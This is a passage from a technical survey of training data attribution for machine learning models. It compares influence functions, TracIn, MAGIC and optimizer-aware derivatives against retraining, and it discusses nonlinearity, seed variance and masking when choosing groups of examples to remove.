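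Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, found a similar pattern while studying a different problem. Someone who downloads a model usually can't rerun its training, and so can't measure what an example contributed to it. They can still measure how sensitive the model is to that example now. Wei and colleagues propose training the final model a little further with and without the example, subtracting one result from the other, and averaging over random seeds:

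$$a_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta_{\text{further, without } i})-\phi(\theta_{\text{further, all data}})\big].$$

The subtraction removes the effect of extra training, which is what spoiled the ImageNet measurements.

They compared several methods with this standard on tables, images and text, using 100 seeds. Plain dot products between the gradients of the training and test examples often matched it well at first, but the match got worse as further training continued. Hessian-based influence functions were steadier but never matched it as closely as the dot products did at their best. All the methods did worse on the image and text models than on the models for tables.

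The recursion for $d_t$ suggests why. If further training starts with $d_0=0$, the derivative after one step is $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta_0)$, which is what the gradient dot product uses. If the curvature is constant and positive, $d_t$ settles at $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$ after long training, which is the usual influence formula. The two kinds of score are derivatives for very short and very long training, and a real run lies between them.

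### Following the derivative through every step

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the derivative for the actual training run. It starts with the gradient of the measured output with respect to the final parameters and works backward. At each step, it records how much the example weights affect the output through that step, then carries the gradient back through the update to the previous step. Summing these contributions gives the exact derivative.

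The nine-copy model shows how this differs from the older formulas. Instead of training to the minimum, start at θ = 0 and take three steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The parameter goes from 0 to 0.18, 0.324 and 0.439. The pull of the nine copies moves it by 0.180, 0.148 and 0.122 in the three steps, and each later step keeps 80% of any earlier change. Working backward, the exact derivative with respect to the copies' common weight is

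$$0.122+0.8\times0.148+0.8^2\times0.180=0.355.$$

TracIn would add the three pulls without the factors of 0.8 and get 0.449. The influence formula, applied at the last parameter value as if training had converged, gives 0.505.

| | Drop in output when the weight falls to 0.99 | Drop in output when the weight falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | 0.0035 | 0.355 |
| TracIn | 0.0045 | 0.449 |
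| Influence formula at the last parameter value | 0.0050 | 0.505 |
| Retraining for three steps | 0.0036 | 0.439 |

Only the exact derivative correctly predicts the effect of the small change. TracIn comes closest for the complete removal because its derivative is too large and linear extrapolation underestimates the effect, so the two errors roughly cancel. A method can therefore predict the effect of a complete removal well even when its derivative is wrong.

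Ilyas and Engstrom retrain with the same seed, so any remaining error comes from the attribution method, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Lee and colleagues also kept the data order fixed in their retraining checks.

On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. The gap was wider on Gemma-2B, a language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned to follow instructions by training a small set of added parameters. When they removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 and the older methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes in loss, but the older methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

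All three methods in this comparison make additive predictions for the same removals, so if the true response were too nonlinear for an additive prediction, MAGIC would have failed too. However, the results don't depend only on how well each method computes a derivative. TRAK, for example, normally averages over several models to estimate the typical result of a training procedure, and even a perfect estimate of that could poorly predict the result for a single seed.

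MAGIC's LDS declined as Ilyas and Engstrom raised the share of data removed toward 20%, and they attribute the decline to curvature. In a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, the exact derivative's LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. Fine-tuning that model on 2,048 passages seems to have left it in a region where its response to removing data was almost perfectly linear.

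These results apply only to smooth training routines. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps and treating the resulting model as the starting point was enough to make a routine smooth, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps. So MAGIC shows that influence can predict the result of a full training run when the routine is smooth, but some runs may still be too unstable for any derivative to help.

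### Cheaper exact derivatives

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every output, and each pass takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, that is about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC take at least 20 times as long. But their running time hardly grows with the number of outputs, while MAGIC's grows in proportion.

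Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward passes by differentiating weighted sums of outputs instead of each output separately. Because differentiation is linear, a few well-chosen sums may capture most of what the separate derivatives contain. Their method, SPELL, chooses sums that should give a high LDS. With 50 passes for 500 outputs, it reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the children's stories with 1% of the data removed. With 100 passes, it reached 0.45 and 0.55. These scores are higher than those of the other methods they tried with the same number of passes, but far below the 0.91 and 0.99 of the full calculation because the derivative is less accurate.

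A companion method, MAGE, is designed to recover the whole table of derivatives. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34, lower than SPELL's. The error measure gives most weight to the outputs with the largest derivatives, while the LDS counts every output equally, so the overall error can be small even when most outputs have poor scores.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) instead carries derivatives forward through training. Under an assumption about the stability of training, the method can predict the effect of deleting data to any chosen accuracy, but halving the error takes roughly four times as much computation and storage. So far, the evidence that real training satisfies this assumption comes from a minimal set of experiments on microgpt, a very small language model.

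### The derivative of the wrong optimizer

Even a method that follows the training path can differentiate the wrong update rule. Most such methods assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters by the gradient times the learning rate. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and uses both to compute each parameter's step. Removing an example changes both averages, and this affects later steps too.

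In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate this mismatch from errors caused by a method's approximations, chiefly the first-order one, and from numerical differences between runs, which they found to be small. Their method, AdamW-influence, differentiates through AdamW's updates. To test it, they dropped one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run and measured the change in loss. In single-epoch runs, this removes the example from training entirely. The table's rank correlations are across individual examples, so they aren't comparable with an LDS.

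| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻⁶ | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁶ | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
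| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula scores highest in every row because it matches the optimizer. It is not better in general. When Deng and colleagues trained the perceptron with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula scored 0.71 and the AdamW formula 0.05.

The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. A higher learning rate makes each step's approximation worse, and the errors accumulate until training ends. Doubling the number of GPT-2 training passages from 512 to 1,024 lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at the highest learning rate, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at the lowest. Near the end of the MNIST runs, the scores ranked the examples within a step almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

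Deng and colleagues attribute nearly all of this remainder to the first-order approximation, which is probably too much. Their formula replaces the Hessian with an average of products of gradients, and for every model except the perceptron it also uses only a random subset of the parameters. Both shortcuts make the derivative less accurate. Linearization error should disappear as the learning rate falls toward zero, and the perceptron's correlation does rise to 0.95. But the convolutional network's correlation is 0.79 at 10⁻⁵ and 0.77 at 10⁻⁶, so something other than linearization error must be lowering it. Computing exact derivatives for the same runs with MAGIC would show how much of the remainder comes from the inaccurate derivative, but Deng and colleagues leave that to future work.

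They also offer a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, the new error is roughly

$$|r_{t,i}|\sim\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert d_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t d_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right),$$

where $d_t$ is the predicted change in the parameters and $\hat v_{t,i}$ is AdamW's running average of the squared gradient. Both terms grow with the square of the predicted change, as second-order errors should. Adding them up over the run gives a number that can flag the examples whose scores deserve the least trust. On the two MNIST networks, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error across 4,992 examples. It measures error in the parameters, though, not in the output that someone wants to explain, and it says nothing about interactions within a group.

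### How much of the failure is linearity?

No experiment divides all the known failures among the three kinds of error, but the CIFAR-10 results allow a rough estimate for random removals of 1%. The older methods' LDS of 0.25 is 0.75 below a perfect score. An exact derivative falls short by 0.04 in Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment and by 0.09 in Chen and colleagues'. Correlations aren't strictly additive, but these gaps suggest that about nine tenths of the older methods' shortfall isn't due to linearity. Wrong derivatives and mismatched questions account for that part, though the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

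Other experiments show that how much each cause contributes depends on the test. Bae and colleagues deleted one example and retrained from scratch, and found that most of the discrepancy arose because the influence estimates and the retraining measured different things. Most of those mismatches disappeared when Deng and colleagues kept the rest of the run fixed, and correcting the optimizer alone removed more than half of GPT-2's shortfall at the higher learning rate in the table. The low ImageNet correlations may come more from noise in the retraining than from errors in the scores.

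Linearity accounts for a larger share of the error as more data is removed. With 5% of CIFAR-10 removed, even the exact derivative falls short by 0.22, and for the nine copies trained to convergence, extrapolation causes all of the error. The nine-tenths estimate also assumes random removals, a fixed seed and a derivative that doesn't overflow, so it can't be applied to a group chosen for its high scores.

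## How far does an exact derivative reach across a whole training run?

Even an exact derivative gives only the slope at the full training set. In the nine-copy model, that slope changed gradually as the weights fell. When training takes thousands of steps, the slope can change much faster, because each step carries earlier changes forward and may enlarge them.

### A ridge between two solutions

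Suppose the training loss is $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and a ridge between them at 0. An early batch that includes one document leaves the parameter at $\theta_0=0.001(w-0.5)$, where $w$ is the document's weight. The rest of training uses other data and moves θ downhill from there. If the steps are very small, the parameter after training time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) is

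$$\theta(t)=\frac{\theta_0e^{t}}{\sqrt{1+\theta_0^2(e^{2t}-1)}}.$$

With the document, θ starts just to the right of the ridge and ends near 1. Without it, θ starts just to the left and ends near −1.

| Training time | Output with the document | Removal effect predicted by the exact derivative | True removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.027 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| 8 | 0.830 | −0.516 | −1.661 |
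| 12 | 1.000 | −0.0003 | −2.000 |

The derivative's prediction of the effect of removing the document is accurate at first, then too small by a factor of three, then useless. By time 12, the parameter has settled into one valley, where a slightly different weight on the document makes almost no difference, but removing the document still sends training into the other valley. A huge derivative is one sign that the prediction holds only for small changes in weight, but here that is true even though the derivative is tiny.

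Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for such ridges in real networks. They copied a partly trained network, slightly perturbed one copy, and finished training both with the same random choices, including data order. Changing a single parameter early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions, with higher loss on the straight line between them, but the same change made later did not. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar effect from an early perturbation of size 10⁻⁷.

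Removing one example from an early batch usually changes many parameters, so it could easily have the same effect. However, two networks separated by a ridge may still give the same answer to a test question, so a ridge does not always make the prediction wrong. The copies also did not diverge exponentially, unlike the runs Schioppa and colleagues compared, in which the data weights differed throughout training. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, although for some language models more pre-training made fine-tuning less stable.

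### Smoothness in the data weights

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, adapt a standard definition of smoothness to training. Applied to data weights, it calls the model output function β-smooth at $w$ if

$$\lVert\nabla f(w)-\nabla f(w')\rVert\le\beta\,\lVert w-w'\rVert\quad\text{for all } w'.$$

The constant β limits how quickly the slope can change. Nobody can check every $w'$, so they choose one direction $v$ and a step $h$, train three models, and compute

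$$S=\left|\frac{f(w+2hv)-2f(w+hv)+f(w)}{h^2}\right|.$$

A low value means the slope barely changes between the first step and the second. The test uses only trained models, so a mistake in computing derivatives cannot affect it. Another version checks whether each model parameter keeps moving in the same direction over both steps. Its value ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means all the parameters do.

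The result depends on the step size $h$. If all the copies in the nine-copy model share one weight, lowering it in steps of 0.01 gives $S=0.17$. Steps of ½, which compare weights of 1, ½ and 0, give $S=2.9$. Training can therefore look smooth near the full dataset even when the slope changes a great deal as the weight falls to 0.

When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard training routines, the derivatives were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the training setup. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they made training smoother by widening the network, normalizing values before each activation function instead of after it, and scaling down the final outputs. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. But they measured smoothness by perturbing the pixels of 1,000 training images in one random direction, and the same changes may help less when someone removes images.

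### Following arithmetic through a full run

*MathaMAGICal* is the most direct test of an exact derivative's reach. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained language models of 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, or families: worked examples with every intermediate result, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal procedures, and code traces. They tested the models on 200 problems that require adding and then multiplying, an order they had left out of the arithmetic training data. The main 152M model solved all 200 after a third of its training, while models that saw no arithmetic solved none. Each attribution score applies to a block of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the measured output is the loss on the test answers.

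They first followed the derivative backward through all 30,518 steps of an 86M run. It grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, so 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰. Taken literally, that score means that removing one block would change the loss by that amount, when a realistic change is a few units at most. The slope could hold only for a change of around 10⁻³⁰ in the block's weight. Single-precision arithmetic, a common format in training, cannot distinguish a weight that close to 1 from 1 itself, so no retraining run in that format could test the prediction.

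Long training does not always make the derivative explode. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proves that under certain conditions it converges to the ordinary influence formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. On a small regression task, predictions from the derivative and the formula had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. But the proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks toward zero and that the derivative stays bounded, which it did not in the 86M run.

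Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then limited the size of the running derivative at each backward step, without changing how the model trained. All the scores became finite, but their LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Neither value was distinguishable from zero with 12 retrained subsets per seed, which are enough to rule out a nearly perfect ranking but not to tell a weak correlation from none. Scores computed with this limit are no longer exact derivatives, so the size of the original scores is better evidence that a linear prediction has no useful range over this run.

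Making training smoother did not solve the problem either. AdamW divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero. Adding a small constant under the root prevents this. In short stretches of training, scores were infinite without the constant and accurate when it was 10⁻⁶. When it was 10⁻⁴, the model never learned the arithmetic.

### One hundred steps at a time

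Scores for short stretches of training were far more accurate. From each of four saved checkpoints of the 152M model, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained for 100 more steps on 25,600 new blocks and computed the exact derivative for those steps alone. They then repeated each stretch 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time.

| Stage of the model | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over eight test problems |
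|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The LDS was lowest when the model had just begun to solve problems. A rapidly changing skill might make the response to data less linear, but one such window from one training run is weak evidence. The scores also predict changes in loss, not in the number of correct answers. In the windows where Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues measured accuracy at both the start and the end, it rose by at most seven problems, so the scores describe a gradual fall in loss that comes before the jump in accuracy.

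At 86M parameters and 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for runs of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. The removals were still a random 1%, so longer training was enough to make the predictions fail. Smaller batches also had lower scores, but across much of the grid they also meant more steps, so the two effects can't be separated.

The four windows are also separate continuations rather than pieces of the original run. The 152M model had trained on 64 blocks per step, while the windows used 512 and a different learning-rate schedule. In the 86M tests, a window with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of only 0.08. The high scores therefore show that the derivative works for a short continuation under favorable settings. Each continuation covers less than 0.5% of the number of blocks in the main run, and everything the model learned earlier is part of its fixed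 starting point.

Deng and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they used scores to choose training data. At each step of training on handwritten digits, they estimated how much each candidate example would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and kept those with the largest estimated reductions. The best of the four values of $K$ they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect but also accumulates more error.

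### Deleting whole families

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also checked which families supplied the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks in each window (the two tails). They then deleted whole families and trained on the remaining data from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems. Each deletion removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, and training ran for eight epochs with three seeds. In the table, a share of 1 means that a family is as common in a tail as in the full data.

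| Deleted family | Relative share of most helpful blocks | Relative share of most harmful blocks | Mean problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text (a quarter of it) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples were common among both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Without them, the model solved no problems, not even the 17 it could solve at the start. Someone who read only the list of harmful blocks might have deleted worked examples, the most important family. The families' average scores also changed sign from one window to the next, so an additive prediction for deleting a whole family would have changed sign too.

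Interaction between examples plausibly explains the mismatch. Removing a few worked examples can help or hurt slightly while thousands of others remain, but removing all of them takes away the only training data in the test's format, so the model may have lost the format as much as the arithmetic. The deletion experiment also removed 12.5% of the blocks instead of 1%, ran for eight epochs instead of two, and measured accuracy instead of loss, so it can't isolate interaction as the cause.

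The tails did agree with the deletions in one respect. The larger an arithmetic family's share of the tails, the more accuracy the model lost when that family was deleted. This held across all four families, but a perfect match would occur by chance about one time in 24, and only the deletions of worked examples and isolated facts differed significantly from random deletion. The result was similar but weaker in the 86M model, which again solved no problems after worked examples were deleted, compared with 45 after random deletion, but showed no significant effect from deleting isolated facts. The tails seem to reflect how sensitive the model is to a family, but they don't show whether the family helps.

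The gain from deleting web text is hard to interpret because the deletion raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%. The study is also narrow, with one kind of synthetic arithmetic, one test format, and four main windows that all branch from a single run. Its only baseline is a simple gradient comparison, because two stronger attribution methods, SOURCE and TrackStar, exceeded the compute budget.

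### Influence that changes during training

A single score for a whole run can also hide changes over time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. It first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, training on the dog lowers the loss on the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network is learning how birds differ from mammals, training on the dog raises the loss on the sparrow. The researchers found the same reversal when they retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses throughout training. Leaving an example out for only a short period had the largest effect when its estimated influence was at its peak.

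Their estimates treat the trained model as a random draw from a distribution over parameters. The influence of example $i$ on an output is then minus the covariance between the loss on that example and the output. Suppose the distribution covers two states of the model, U and V, with probabilities π and 1 − π. The covariance gains the term

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_i^U-\mu_i^V)(\mu_\phi^U-\mu_\phi^V),$$

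where $\mu_i$ is the average loss on the example in each state and $\mu_\phi$ is the average output. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the states are equally likely and below 0.05 when one has a probability of 95%. Influence can therefore spike while a model moves from one state to another, most of all for examples on which the states differ. Real optimizers don't draw parameters from this distribution, and Lee, Smith and colleagues name this as the main gap in the theory.

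In the Pythia language models, the estimated influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to strengthen about 128 steps into training, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. The estimated influence between opening and closing brackets changed sign. No retraining was done to confirm these estimates. The study did test an intervention in a small language model. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as the model began to learn them sped up learning more than doing so earlier.

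Methods that add up an example's contributions over a run, such as TracIn, may give a score near zero to an example that helped early and hurt later. That score can be accurate for the effect of removing the example throughout training, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of removing it from one stage.

Whether influence fades as a model learns can depend on whether it is measured in absolute terms or relative to the loss. Across the four windows of the arithmetic study, the typical effect of removing 1% of the blocks shrank by a factor of 44. The loss shrank by a factor of about 600, so the effect grew from 0.08% to 1.1% of the remaining loss.

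### This model or the training recipe

An attribution score can answer a question about one particular model or about the average result of a training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two by splitting the expected error of a prediction $\hat f(w)$ over random seeds:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[f(w)].$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first term. The second term comes from the seed, and fixing the seed makes it zero, but no score based on the data alone can reduce it.

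In the arithmetic study, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The scores barely correlated, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, and correlations between different seeds were no higher. Inaccurate scores probably don't explain this, since scores from similar windows predicted retraining well within their own runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports similar inconsistency for influence functions, TRAK and TracIn when only the order of the data changes. In one comparison, an example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came late.

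Averaging over seeds can recover whatever the runs have in common, but it may take many runs. If scores from two runs correlate at 0.05, the standard formula for the reliability of an average implies that two separate averages of 76 runs each would correlate at 0.8.

An average of exact derivatives over seeds can converge especially slowly, as the ridge example shows. Suppose the seed adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the starting point. After long training, removing the document changes the output from 1 to −1 in 38% of models and leaves the rest unchanged. The average output falls by 0.77, and the slope of the average predicts a fall of 0.70, so the effect on the recipe's average is nearly linear. But the exact derivative is close to zero for almost every seed. At time 12, fewer than 1% of seeds account for 90% of the average slope, and a sample of ten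 would probably include none of them.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes over seeds, not just the average. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Finding the second point would add little to an LDS based on averages over seeds.

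They also argue that leave-one-out retraining is a valid but noisy test of attribution. If removing an example shifts the average loss by 0.01 and the loss varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating the shift with a standard error of 0.005 takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. A low correlation over a few retrained models may therefore be only weak evidence against the scores.

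In the arithmetic study, results were more stable for larger units of data. Changing the seed, batch size and optimizer scrambled the rankings of individual blocks, but the families' shares of the tails stayed similar. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) build on this kind of regularity in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, where they propose using attribution to find properties of useful data, then testing those properties in new runs. They also warn that removing a document, changing its weight and changing the mixture of sources are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a prediction about another.

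## Do scores that predict random removals also predict chosen ones?

Researchers usually check attribution scores by removing random training examples. But people who use the scores tend to care about removing particular examples, such as everything from one website or the hundred documents that matter most to some behavior. Scores that rank the effects of random removals almost perfectly can still fail to predict the effect of removing such a group.

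### What a random subset tests

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) defines the LDS over subsets drawn uniformly from all subsets of a fixed size. If one source supplies 200 of 100,000 training documents, a random half of the data leaves out about 100 of them, and between 86 and 114 in 95% of cases. Removing a random 1% of the data takes out about two of them, and almost never more than eight.

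Now suppose the source's effect on the output stays the same as long as at least 20 of its documents remain. None of the retrained models in either test would then show an effect from removing the source's documents. Scores of zero for all 200 documents could give an LDS close to 1, even if removing the whole source would end the behavior.

Measuring the LDS more accurately would not show whether scores predict the effects of chosen removals, because the LDS is a correlation over random subsets. Vary and colleagues show that the usual procedure underestimates the LDS, because differences between random seeds add noise to the measured outputs. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, the seed caused 3.4 times as much variance as the choice of subset. With five seeds per subset, even perfect scores would reach a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1+3.43/5}$, or about 0.77. Their correction removes this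 bias and can reproduce the usual five-seed result with two to five times fewer retrainings.

Hu and colleagues raise a different objection, asking whether a high LDS comes from better attribution or only from a closer fit to a questionable assumption of additivity. *RL-IF* (2026), which applies attribution to reinforcement learning, also notes that the metric assumes roughly additive effects. The objection needs some qualification. The outputs in the LDS come from retrained models, so a method can get a high score only if sums of its individual scores rank those outputs well.

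The LDS, however, does not measure how well a method predicts interactions. Heidari and colleagues measured how much this can matter on a reasoning task with eight groups of training data. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.74 when they predicted each subset's output directly with a kernel datamodel. It fell to 0.39 when they reduced the same datamodel to one Shapley value per group and added those values up, as the LDS requires.

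They also compared random and chosen removals on the three-step arithmetic task described earlier, using the fitted datamodels to predict the outputs for new random subsets and the effect of removing every group that teaches one step. The two error measures have different units, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Datamodel | Error on new subsets | Error on removing all sources of one step |
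|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.67 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.35 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.34 | 3.87 |
| With selected terms up to triples | 0.27 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.26 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network (tensor train) | 0.07 | 1.40 |

Adding terms for pairs and triples roughly halved the linear datamodel's error on new subsets but made its error on the chosen removal 41% larger. Keeping only selected terms lowered the error on new subsets further but raised the error on the chosen removal to more than twice the linear datamodel's. This may be because a polynomial with many terms can fit well where it has plenty of data but predict badly elsewhere. The task contains strong interactions by design, so the reversal may be less common in ordinary data.

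Scores that predict the effects of random removals sometimes also predict the effects of chosen ones. The linear datamodels that Ilyas and colleagues fitted to random halves of CIFAR-10 predicted the effects of deliberately chosen removals with a correlation of 0.96. But in the arithmetic study by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, scores with a high LDS did not reliably predict the sign of the effect of deleting a whole family.

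### Two points that hide each other

Statisticians use the term masking for cases in which one influential data point hides the effect of another. It can happen with very little data. Take six points, two at (10, 10), two at (1, 10) and two at (1, −12), and fit a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$. The least-squares slope is

$$\theta=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{196}{204}=0.961.$$

The two far points at (10, 10) keep the slope near 1, and without them it would be −4/4, or −1. But removing only one of them leaves a slope of 96/104, or 0.923, because the other still keeps it close to 1. Removing one of the points at (1, 10) lowers the slope slightly more, to 186/203, or 0.916.

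| Pair removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of separate removal effects | True change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both points at (10, 10) | −0.038 | −0.075 | −1.961 |
| Both points at (1, 10) | −0.089 | −0.089 | −0.089 |
| One of each | −0.064 | −0.082 | −0.126 |

Someone who ranks pairs by either sum would pick the points at (1, 10) and miss a pair with 22 times the effect. Both sums are almost exactly right for the top-ranked pair, so retraining without it would not reveal the mistake.

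Moving the far points farther out makes the masking worse. If they are at (100, 100), their separate effects add up to −0.0008, while their joint effect is −2.00. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* proves more generally that, in regression through the origin, the sum of two such points' separate effects tends to zero as the points move away together, whatever their joint effect is.

Influence functions can also fail to identify a single influential point when no other point masks it. The same study generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), which pulls the fitted slope to nearly 1. The added point's influence estimate is tiny because the fitted line passes almost exactly through it, so the search based on influence picked an ordinary point instead. Computing the exact effect of removing each point separately solves this problem but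 not masking, since even those exact effects give the wrong ranking in the six-point example.

### Searching for the most influential group

Economists search for influential groups to test whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of observations. In one trial of small loans, dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households reversed the sign of the result and made it statistically significant. Trying every possible group is impractical because, at one second per analysis, checking every set of 16 households would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

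An additive search scores each example once and takes the $k$ highest. If effects were additive, this would find the best group of size $k$. A greedy search removes the highest-scoring example, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples and repeats.

On the six points, a greedy search for the pair that lowers the slope most first removes a point at (1, 10), then a far point. The slope falls to 0.835, whereas removing the best pair would lower it to −1. Hu and colleagues prove that greedy search can fail in this way. When the example with the largest separate effect is not in the most influential group, the search removes it first and never puts it back. A third removal takes out the other far point and lowers the slope to −4.67, so the search still correctly shows that a few points control the slope's sign.

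Greedy search does better than additive search when the effects of removing two examples partly cancel. Suppose removing A or B alone lowers the output, but removing B after A raises it again. An additive search removes both because both have high scores. A greedy search removes A, rescores B, and keeps B in the training set. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their regression setting, greedy search finds the best pair if that pair includes the single most influential example.

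*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* tested the searches on linear regressions in which dropping less than 1% of the data can change the sign of a slope. A search failed if refitting without its chosen points did not change the sign. In one simulation, ten far points among 1,010 raised the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Additive searches chose a mixture of far and ordinary points and failed, whether they used influence estimates or the exact effect of removing each point alone. Greedy searches chose exactly the ten far points.

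The same thing happened with real measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells. Dropping 172 of 65,539 observations changes the slope between two genes from 0.536 to −0.003. Greedy searches found these 172, but additive searches did not change the sign even when allowed to drop up to 656. In data on house prices and swimming pools, dropping three of 340 houses changed the sign, and again only the additive searches failed. Only the greedy search based on exact effects passed every test in the study.

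These tests show that additive searches can fail on realistic data, but they don't measure how often. The study was designed to find failures, though it also includes real datasets on which every method succeeded. It thinned the housing data so that three houses would make up about 1% of the sample. Greedy search has no general guarantee either, and it fails on some artificial datasets.

Hu and colleagues found that greedy search also beat additive search for logistic regression and for a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, at every group size they tried. For the network, they averaged over five models and used approximate scores.

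The main obstacle for larger models is compute. On a simulated regression with 75,000 points and 50 features, the exact greedy search took 75 seconds, while the exact additive search took 0.05 seconds. For a neural network, removing $k$ examples one at a time requires $k$ rounds of retraining and rescoring, and averaging over five models multiplies that by five. Removing examples in larger batches would take less compute, but examples within a batch could mask one another.

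Language models show a similar pattern, though masking may not be the main cause. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the source documents when each fact had one document and 45% when each had fifty. But using the changed loss described earlier and averaging over only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. So the gradients contained much of the information, but the usual scores had diluted it.

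### Corrections to the parameter movement

Influence functions fail for the far points in the six-point example because they predict a change in the slope that is about fifty times too small. Two of the proposed corrections are meant to improve that prediction.

The rescaled influence functions of Rubinstein and Hopkins correct each example's influence for its leverage. In linear regression, this gives the exact effect of removing that example alone, so the rescaled predictions for the six points are the sums of separate effects in the table. For the far pair, rescaling doubles the estimate from −0.038 to −0.075, but the true effect is −1.961.

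The theory behind the method excludes this case. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled prediction stays close to the Newton estimate for groups of up to

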